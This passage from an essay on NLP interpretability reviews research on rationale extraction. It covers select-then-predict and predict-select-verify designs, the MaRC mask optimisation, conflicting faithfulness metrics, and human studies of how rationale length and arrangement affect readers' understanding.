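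In the new order, the predictor reads every word before any are selected, so the selection no longer guarantees that the predictor didn't use the other words. The last step verifies only that the selected words are enough to produce the same answer. The imaginary film-review classifier would pass with "extraordinarily horrendous", even though it had used "waste". Jacovi and Goldberg also concede that "nice" would probably remain poor evidence for the verdict on the book holder.

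To get more useful evidence, they draw on research on human explanation, which finds that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than a particular alternative. In their method, the user names another class and highlights words that seem to support it. If the predictor, given those words, predicts that class, a search finds the fewest words that must be added to restore the original answer.

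For example, a classifier labelled a news story about a flaw in Siemens phones as science and technology instead of business. Given only the body of the article, it answered "business", but adding any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline changed the answer to science and technology. A developer can therefore see which words change the answer. Brevity is also more useful here than in a penalty on the whole rationale, because the search looks for the fewest words that separate the two answers and leaves the surrounding evidence in view.

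Zheng and colleagues see the same fault in select-then-predict models as Jacovi and Goldberg but propose a different solution. They want the rationale to come before the prediction, with the selector collecting all the relevant evidence without favouring a side and the predictor then weighing it. They also object that verification runs the model on text with words missing, which may be so unlike its training data that the answer is arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg partly anticipate this by including randomly highlighted texts in the predictor's training.

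Both positions allow for a selector that people could understand and that didn't depend on the answer, but neither offers an example among the trained models. A fixed rule might qualify, such as selecting every sentence that mentions smell. Anyone could check that rule, and it would select complaints as readily as praise. But its selections would often be long, and training a selector on prediction errors and a length penalty would tend to push it away from such a rule. Until someone builds a selector that is both checkable and accurate, predict-select-verify seems the more honest option, because the claim made for it is smaller and can be supported.

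### Finding the words without a selector

Later work follows the same order with a more demanding search. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, explain a classifier already trained on full texts. Their method, MaRC, adjusts a separate mask for each text instead of using a selector network. The mask gives every word a value λ between 0 and 1. The lower a word's value, the more MaRC blends it with padding, which the classifier has learned to ignore.

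The method minimises

−L(selected text) + L(complement) + α · (average of λ)² + a smoothness term

where L is a score for how strongly the classifier supports the class in question. The first term rewards sufficiency and the second rewards comprehensiveness. The third is a sparsity penalty, but it differs from the fixed price per word of Lei and colleagues. Because it squares the average, keeping 20% of the text costs four times as much as keeping 10%, so each further word is more expensive than the last. The smoothness term encourages neighbouring words to have similar values.

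The method avoids a dominant selector, because no component is trained across many texts to steer the classifier. The second term also penalises a rationale like "nice", which would leave most of the favourable evidence in the complement. Zheng and colleagues require the selection to be made before the decision, and the method doesn't do this. It also relies on the classifier's response to partly masked text, and optimisation is good at finding inputs to which networks respond strangely. Brinner and Zarrieß add random noise during the search to reduce this risk.

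They tested MaRC on film reviews in which people had marked an average of 31.4% of the words. The table includes two of the other methods they compared and two versions of MaRC with part of the objective removed.

| Method | F1 with human marking | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.473 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| LIME | 0.436 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
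| Shapley sampling | 0.428 | −0.015 | 0.728 |
| MaRC without sparsity penalty | 0.349 | 0.120 | 0.266 |
| MaRC without complement term | 0.396 | 0.052 | 0.304 |

Removing the sparsity penalty made every score worse. This supports using the penalty, but it isn't evidence that short rationales are more faithful. Both faithfulness scores are averages over 19 lengths, from the top 5% of words to the top 95%, so they measure how well a method ranks the words. Without a penalty, the mask can satisfy the other terms by keeping nearly every word, which leaves the words unranked. The penalty forces the method to rank the words by importance, even if the reader later sees a third of the text.

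Shapley sampling adds words to an empty text in random order and records how much each one changes the prediction. It had the best faithfulness scores but agreed less with people than MaRC did. Brinner and Zarrieß find its scores unsurprising because the method closely resembles the way they are calculated. The scores therefore partly reflect how closely a method resembles the test.

MaRC takes two or three minutes to explain one BERT prediction. Brinner and Zarrieß also expect its rationales to be incomprehensible if the classifier's reasoning is unlike a person's, as a faithful method's rationales should be in that case.

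### Faithful to which claim?

Researchers can't settle these disputes just by measuring faithfulness, because the measures can disagree, as the previous section showed. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, found that an explanation of a graph model can be faithful by one metric and unfaithful by another. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this should be expected because a rationale is ambiguous. It might mean that the prediction depends on the selected words, or that those words are enough to produce it, and one of these can be true of a model when the other is false.

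They illustrate this with a model that has four input features and gives the full input a score of 20. Deleting one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Each of three explanations assigns an importance to every feature, and the two features with the highest importance count as its rationale. Infidelity, a third criterion, is the average squared difference between the drop an explanation implies for each feature and the actual drop.

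| Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| Features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation ranks highest on each of the three criteria. The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but it ranks last on the other two criteria.

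Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight criteria and conclude that they test different claims rather than measure one quantity with varying success. Their case study is the notice an American lender must send to state its principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by dividing the gap between the applicant's score and an approved applicant's among the factors.

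Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice limited to two reasons lists the missed payments and the enquiries. These are the two largest shares of the total, but correcting either of the omitted factors alone would lower the score by 4. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

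The official interpretation of the lending rules requires the reasons to describe the factors "actually considered or scored". A select-then-predict model would probably have trouble meeting that standard, because its selector considers every factor, including those it withholds from the predictor.

### What a short selection can support

The claims that a rationale can support depend on how the model produced it.

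| Claim | Select-then-predict | Predict-select-verify |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor received no other words | Yes | No |
| The predictor gives this answer from the selection alone | Yes, but possibly by decoding a signal | Yes, but it may have relied on other words in the full text |
| The unselected words had no effect on the answer | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| The selection contains all the evidence the model used | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
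| The selector chose the words before anything decided the answer | Not guaranteed | No |

Shortening the rationale doesn't change any of the table's negative entries to a yes. The first two rows hold for a rationale of any length, and the fourth becomes harder to satisfy as the rationale gets shorter.

Most readers probably have the third row in mind when they see a highlight, and researchers can test it directly. They can change an unselected word and run the whole model again, including the selector. In the example about Iran, this would expose the problem, because the answer would flip even though the original rationale contained only "disappointed". Zheng and colleagues ran a similar perturbation test but set aside the cases in which the prediction changed, which are the ones that would show how often words outside the rationale affect the answer. A single flip would prove that an unselected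 word can affect the answer, but finding none among a few dozen changes would be weak evidence that the rest of the text didn't matter.

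## Whether people understand more from shorter rationales

Premise 1 is that people understand a short selection more easily than a long one. The experiments with rules and apartment prices support this only indirectly, because the participants didn't read extracts from a text.

Researchers who have tested rationales and highlights on readers have measured at least five different things:

- guessing the right label from the rationale alone
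- predicting what the model will do with another input
- noticing when the model is wrong
- making better decisions with the model's help
- finding the rationale easy to read, or preferring it to another kind of explanation

Premise 1 could be true of one of these and false of another. Only the second and third clearly require the reader to understand something about the model, but the most direct test of rationale length measured the first.

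### Guessing the sentiment from part of a review

To test readers, Shen and colleagues used all five versions of LimitedInk, which keep between 10% and 50% of a text. They chose 100 film reviews with correct model predictions and extracted a rationale of each length from every review. Readers probably guess better when they see more words, so the researchers compared the rationales with random extracts that had the same number of words and about as many pieces.

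Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw one extract per review, with ellipses of random length in place of the missing text. They guessed whether the full review was positive or negative and rated their confidence. Anyone who saw the same review at several lengths could have pieced it together, so the researchers divided 200 recruits into ten groups and showed each person only one version of each review. Of the recruits, 110 took part, and they completed 1,169 of the 1,400 planned assignments, each with five reviews.

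When readers saw 10% of a review, they guessed its sentiment correctly 61% of the time with LimitedInk's rationales and 63% of the time with random text. Longer rationales did better than random text. The table gives the F1 scores of readers' guesses for negative reviews.

| Share of the review shown | LimitedInk | Random text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
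| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.08 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of more text starts to level off at about 40% of the review, whereas most earlier work on these reviews extracted 10% to 30%. The levelling off is clear for negative reviews but less so for positive ones, where F1 still rose from 0.81 at 40% to 0.85 at 50%.

These percentages don't apply to other texts. Film reviews in this collection average about 774 words, so 10% is roughly 77 words, more than half the length of an average beer review. Even the shortest rationales in this study were therefore much longer than the six-word phrase about a beer's colour.

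### What the 10% result supports

Shen and colleagues describe accuracy at the 10% length as lower than for random text, but the data support only the claim that it was no better. Each of the ten combinations of length and method received about 585 guesses. The observed difference was two percentage points, and the margin of error was about six points if the guesses were independent.

The LimitedInk study reports a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02) in which labels readers guessed, not in how often they were right. It coded "positive" as 1 and "negative" as 2, then compared the averages, which were 1.24 for LimitedInk and 1.32 for random text. Two groups can have different averages and still be equally accurate.

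The reported standard deviations, 0.71 and 0.54, are also too large for a code with only ones and twos, where the maximum is about 0.5. Readers had a third option, which was to report that the input was empty. If the researchers coded that answer as 0, the figures imply that readers chose it for about 16% of LimitedInk's extracts and 4% of the random ones. This coding is a guess, but if it's right, LimitedInk's short rationales looked like a data error more often than the random ones did.

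A larger limitation is that readers were guessing the sentiment of a review, not explaining a model. The model's predictions for these reviews were all correct, so a reader who knew nothing about the model could get a perfect score by understanding the review, and there were no mistakes to spot. The task also favours long extracts, since seeing more of a review usually makes its verdict clearer. The gap between rationales and random text is therefore more informative than the rise in accuracy with length.

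The study covers one dataset and one kind of model, and a better selector might find a more useful 10%. Shen and colleagues also report no reading times, although saving time was the clearest benefit of brevity in the experiments with rules. Even so, the results count against assuming that the shortest sufficient rationale is best for readers. LimitedInk's shortest rationales came from reviews the model had classified correctly, and they helped people no more than random pieces of the same reviews.

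### The same number of words in one piece or many

The arrangement of a rationale can matter as much as its length. Jain and colleagues had crowd workers label film reviews from extracts alone. They also tested scattered words and 100 answers to questions about a passage. They kept the automatic extracts about the same length within each dataset. Workers also rated how easy each extract was to read, from 1 to 5. The accuracy figures use the majority answer of three people.

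| Extract | Film reviews: accuracy | Film reviews: readability | Passage questions: accuracy | Passage questions: readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 99% | 3.82 | 87% | 4.16 |
| Random, one piece | 84% | 3.80 | 65% | 3.49 |
| Random, scattered | 65% | 2.07 | 58% | 2.39 |
| Lei and colleagues, one piece | 88% | 4.17 | 57% | 3.63 |
| Lei and colleagues, scattered | 84% | 2.90 | 66% | 2.19 |
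| FRESH, one piece | 92% | 3.88 | 69% | 3.68 |
| FRESH, scattered | 87% | 3.63 | 65% | 2.50 |

For film reviews, joining the random words into one piece raised accuracy by 19 points without adding any words. A penalty on the number of words can't produce this gain, though a continuity penalty might. The result fits the idea that readers handle a phrase as one chunk.

Readability was a poor guide to whether readers got the answer right. For film reviews, the continuous extracts from the model of Lei and colleagues were the easiest to read, but readers were 11 points less accurate with them than with the passages people had marked. For the passage questions, readers found that model's continuous extracts much easier to read than its scattered ones but answered less accurately with them.

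The 84% for random text isn't directly comparable with the much lower results for random text in Shen and colleagues' study, because Jain and colleagues showed a single piece of text and counted the majority of three answers. If three people answer independently and are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time.

### How much text people mark

Carton and colleagues compared human rationales in six datasets and found no standard length. If short selections were naturally easier to understand, we might expect people to mark short ones when asked for evidence.

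| Dataset | Average text (words) | Average rationale (words) | Share of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 774.3 | 82.4 | 11.3% |
| WikiAttack (personal attacks in comments) | 51.8 | 6.5 | 19.1% |
| MultiRC (questions about a passage) | 321.7 | 69.8 | 22.9% |
| FEVER (factual claims) | 320.7 | 53.6 | 24.0% |
| E-SNLI (pairs of sentences) | 21.3 | 5.0 | 25.2% |
| SST (film review sentences) | 19.3 | 6.5 | 34.6% |

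These figures depend on the annotators' instructions and on the unit of text being marked. The rationales in MultiRC and FEVER are whole sentences, while Carton and colleagues derived those for SST from sentiment ratings of individual phrases. For film reviews, Jain and colleagues give 31%, compared with the 11.3% above, probably because their figure comes from a portion of the data that annotators had marked more thoroughly. A designer who matched the length of human rationales could therefore choose about 10% or about 30% for the same kind of review.

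Human rationales aren't always sufficient either. In one FEVER example, the claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator marked evidence for the date but omitted the album's title, and the rationale's sufficiency score was 0.005 out of 1. A person who saw only the marked words also couldn't tell which album the date referred to.

A low sufficiency score can also depend on the model. In five of the six datasets, sufficiency was lower for RoBERTa, a BERT variant and the most accurate model tested, than for two simple classifiers. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) concludes that sufficiency captures how much the text outside the rationale affects the prediction, so a low score doesn't show that a person would find the marked words uninformative.

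### Highlights as help with a decision

People often see highlights inside the full text, so they can also read the context. Lai and Tan (2018) tested this setup in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, using hotel reviews, half genuine and half written to deceive. A linear classifier told them apart with 87% accuracy. In each condition, 80 Mechanical Turk workers judged 20 reviews each, and the help they received varied between conditions.

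Without help, people were right 51.1% of the time, which is about chance. Highlighting the ten words with the largest weights in the classifier improved accuracy only slightly. Showing the classifier's answer alone raised it to 61.9%, and showing the answer with the ten words shaded by importance raised it to 72.5%.

Most of the last gain, which seems to support short highlights, came from people following the classifier more often. With the shaded words, they agreed with it 78.7% of the time. If they had agreed equally often whether it was right or wrong, they would have been correct on 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13, or about 71% of reviews, close to the 72.5% observed. Lai and Tan found no significant difference between how often people in this condition followed correct and incorrect answers.

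Highlighting ten random words also made people follow the classifier more often, 73.4% of the time. The real highlights had a larger effect, so the choice of words mattered too. But a designer who measured only trust or accuracy could mistake persuasion for understanding. If the classifier were usually wrong, the same persuasion would make people's decisions worse.

Some participants learned a rule from the highlights. One noticed that "My" and "I" were common in a deceptive example and looked for them in later reviews. Lai and Tan suspect that the small gain from highlights alone came from such training examples. They always highlighted ten words, so their experiment doesn't show whether five or twenty would have worked better.

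In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied people who checked answers that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

People judged the answers faster with the three paragraphs than with the full article, and about as accurately. Irons and colleagues suggest that the full article may be better for more complex answers. The written explanations also saved time but made people accept more wrong answers. This is good evidence that extracts can help people catch errors, although a search method chose the paragraphs to match the answer, so they weren't a model's rationale. The researchers settled on three paragraphs as a rule of thumb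 and didn't compare other numbers.

Readers may nevertheless prefer written explanations. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to rate two kinds of explanation for fake-review detection: word highlights and text written by a language model. They based the written explanations on interviews about how people judge reviews. Participants rated the written explanations higher on measures including understandability, satisfaction, trust and persuasiveness. Persuasiveness can also do harm, since the written explanations in Irons and colleagues' study persuaded people to accept wrong answers. Ratings like these measure preference and can't show whether people understood the model.

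### A legal expert and the European Court of Human Rights

Very short pieces of text are a particular problem when the evidence is a sequence of events. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. They extracted rationales with MaRC, which optimises a mask for each text, and with ISR, their adaptation of the method in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*.

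One legal expert marked rationales in ten cases. A second expert then read all three sets of rationales for each case, 30 sets in total, without the surrounding text, and judged whether each set supported a violation and whether it was enough to conclude that one had occurred. ISR's rationales failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's failed both in seven.

The second expert often couldn't make sense of the extracts. They included "stated that, based", strings of numbers, and clauses cut off just before an important legal term. The first expert had instead marked whole paragraphs or long continuous passages, which preserved the order of events.

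Across the ten cases, the human rationales contained 3,959 tokens in 91 pieces, or about 44 tokens per piece, while MaRC's contained 5,183 tokens in 168 pieces, or about 31 per piece. A sparsity penalty measures only the total number of tokens, so it misses this difference in piece length. Namazov and colleagues didn't vary length while holding the method constant, so they can't separate the effect of length from the effect of which words were chosen.

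The expert's verdict also doesn't show that the rationales were unfaithful. MaRC scored 0.61 for normalised sufficiency and 0.78 for normalised comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random scores. The classifier may have depended on fragments that make no legal sense, as the model in the radiology example depended on the hospital's name.

Namazov and colleagues tried replacing the second expert with three openly available language models. The best agreement on sufficiency was a Cohen's kappa of 0.40 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71. With only 30 sets of rationales, this estimate is too uncertain to justify using those models in place of a lawyer.

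### Predicting the model's next answer

A stricter test of understanding is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do with a new input. Hong and Roth (2026) ran a large test of this kind in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, but used language models as judges instead of people. Three other models answered 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same passage. A judge saw the first question and a model's answer, with or without an explanation, and predicted that model's answer to the second question.

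The table shows how much each explanation increased the percentage of exactly correct predictions about one of the models, Llama 3.

| Explanation | Average words | Gain with GPT-5-mini as judge | Gain with DeepSeek-R1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important token | 10 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Model's justification after answering | 26 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Important evidence rewritten fluently | 31 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
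| Model's reasoning before answering | 31 | 24.0 | 17.9 |
| Most important sentence | 36 | 16.9 | 3.9 |
| Most important sentence and token | 45 | 8.9 | 3.9 |

The ten-word explanation was useless, but it contained only one word of evidence. The other nine were a fixed phrase identifying that word as the most important token. Length alone doesn't explain the other results. The reasoning and the rewritten evidence were equally long but had very different effects. Adding a token to the most important sentence reduced the gain with one judge and made no difference with the other.

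Hong and Roth also varied the amount of evidence directly. When they raised the number of sentences from one to three, the average gain across the three models rose from 13.8 to 16.9 points. Raising the number of tokens had almost no effect.

These gains may not reflect an understanding of the model. The judge's prompts contained the questions and the model's answer but not the passage, so a sentence from the passage could help the judge work out the second answer. Even a randomly chosen sentence raised accuracy by 4.5 points for Llama 3. Llama 3's reasoning also improved predictions about the other two models by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama 3 itself. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about the passage that would help the judge predict any competent model's answers.

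There is less evidence from people. Zheng and colleagues' matching test, in which readers had to recognise a selector's real highlights, had only four participants. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) describes a study of single words whose learned meaning is surprising, such as "problems" as a sign of a positive review. Without supporting information, people correctly judged which label these words predicted 50% of the time, the same as guessing. They did significantly better when they could see how often each word occurred with each label. The researchers had deliberately picked confusing words, so most one-word rationales would probably be clearer. But when a model has learned something unexpected, the reader needs more than the word itself.

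### What the best length depends on

How much context a reader needs depends on the task and the reader's purpose. "Extraordinarily horrendous" is enough to guess the sentiment of a film review, but a date is useless for checking a claim unless the reader knows what happened on it, and a ruling about an unfair trial may depend on the order of a dozen events. A few highlighted words may be enough to find the relevant part of a contract, but a reader checking whether the model missed an exception needs the surrounding clauses.

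Even within a task, how much of a text people mark depends on the correct label. In the Wikipedia comments that Carton and colleagues studied, annotators marked about 35% of a comment that contained a personal attack and less than 5% of one that didn't. In the sentence pairs, they marked nearly 40% when one sentence followed from the other and 16% when the two were logically unrelated. A fixed selection rate would be too high for some of these texts and too low for others.

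*Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* partly addresses this by setting the rationale length separately for each text, and most of the longer texts didn't need the maximum. But it bases the length on changes in the model's prediction, which don't measure whether a reader can follow the rationale.

Readers also differ in how they respond to highlighted text. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with people from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, on decisions about tutoring. The two groups did about equally well without AI help, but the Prolific participants did better than the tutors when they saw highlighted text, perhaps because the tutors gave the AI's suggestions less weight. A display tested only on crowd workers may therefore not work the same way for professionals.

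A reader's existing beliefs also matter. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that AI suggestions helped with long texts when they pointed people to information they had missed and could easily check. People who had already formed a strong opinion tended to override the suggestions. On this account, a short highlight is useful because it makes checking easy, but readers need access to the rest of the text to do the checking.

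Readers may also draw conclusions from which words a rationale includes. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) models an algorithm that chooses which facts to show a person. The best selection for someone who takes the facts at face value can differ from the best one for someone who also asks why the algorithm chose them, and a selection designed for the second person may confuse the first. For instance, if a rationale omits a product's price, one reader may infer that the price didn't matter, while another may not think about it. A longer rationale wouldn't settle whether that inference is right unless the designer also explained what an omission means.
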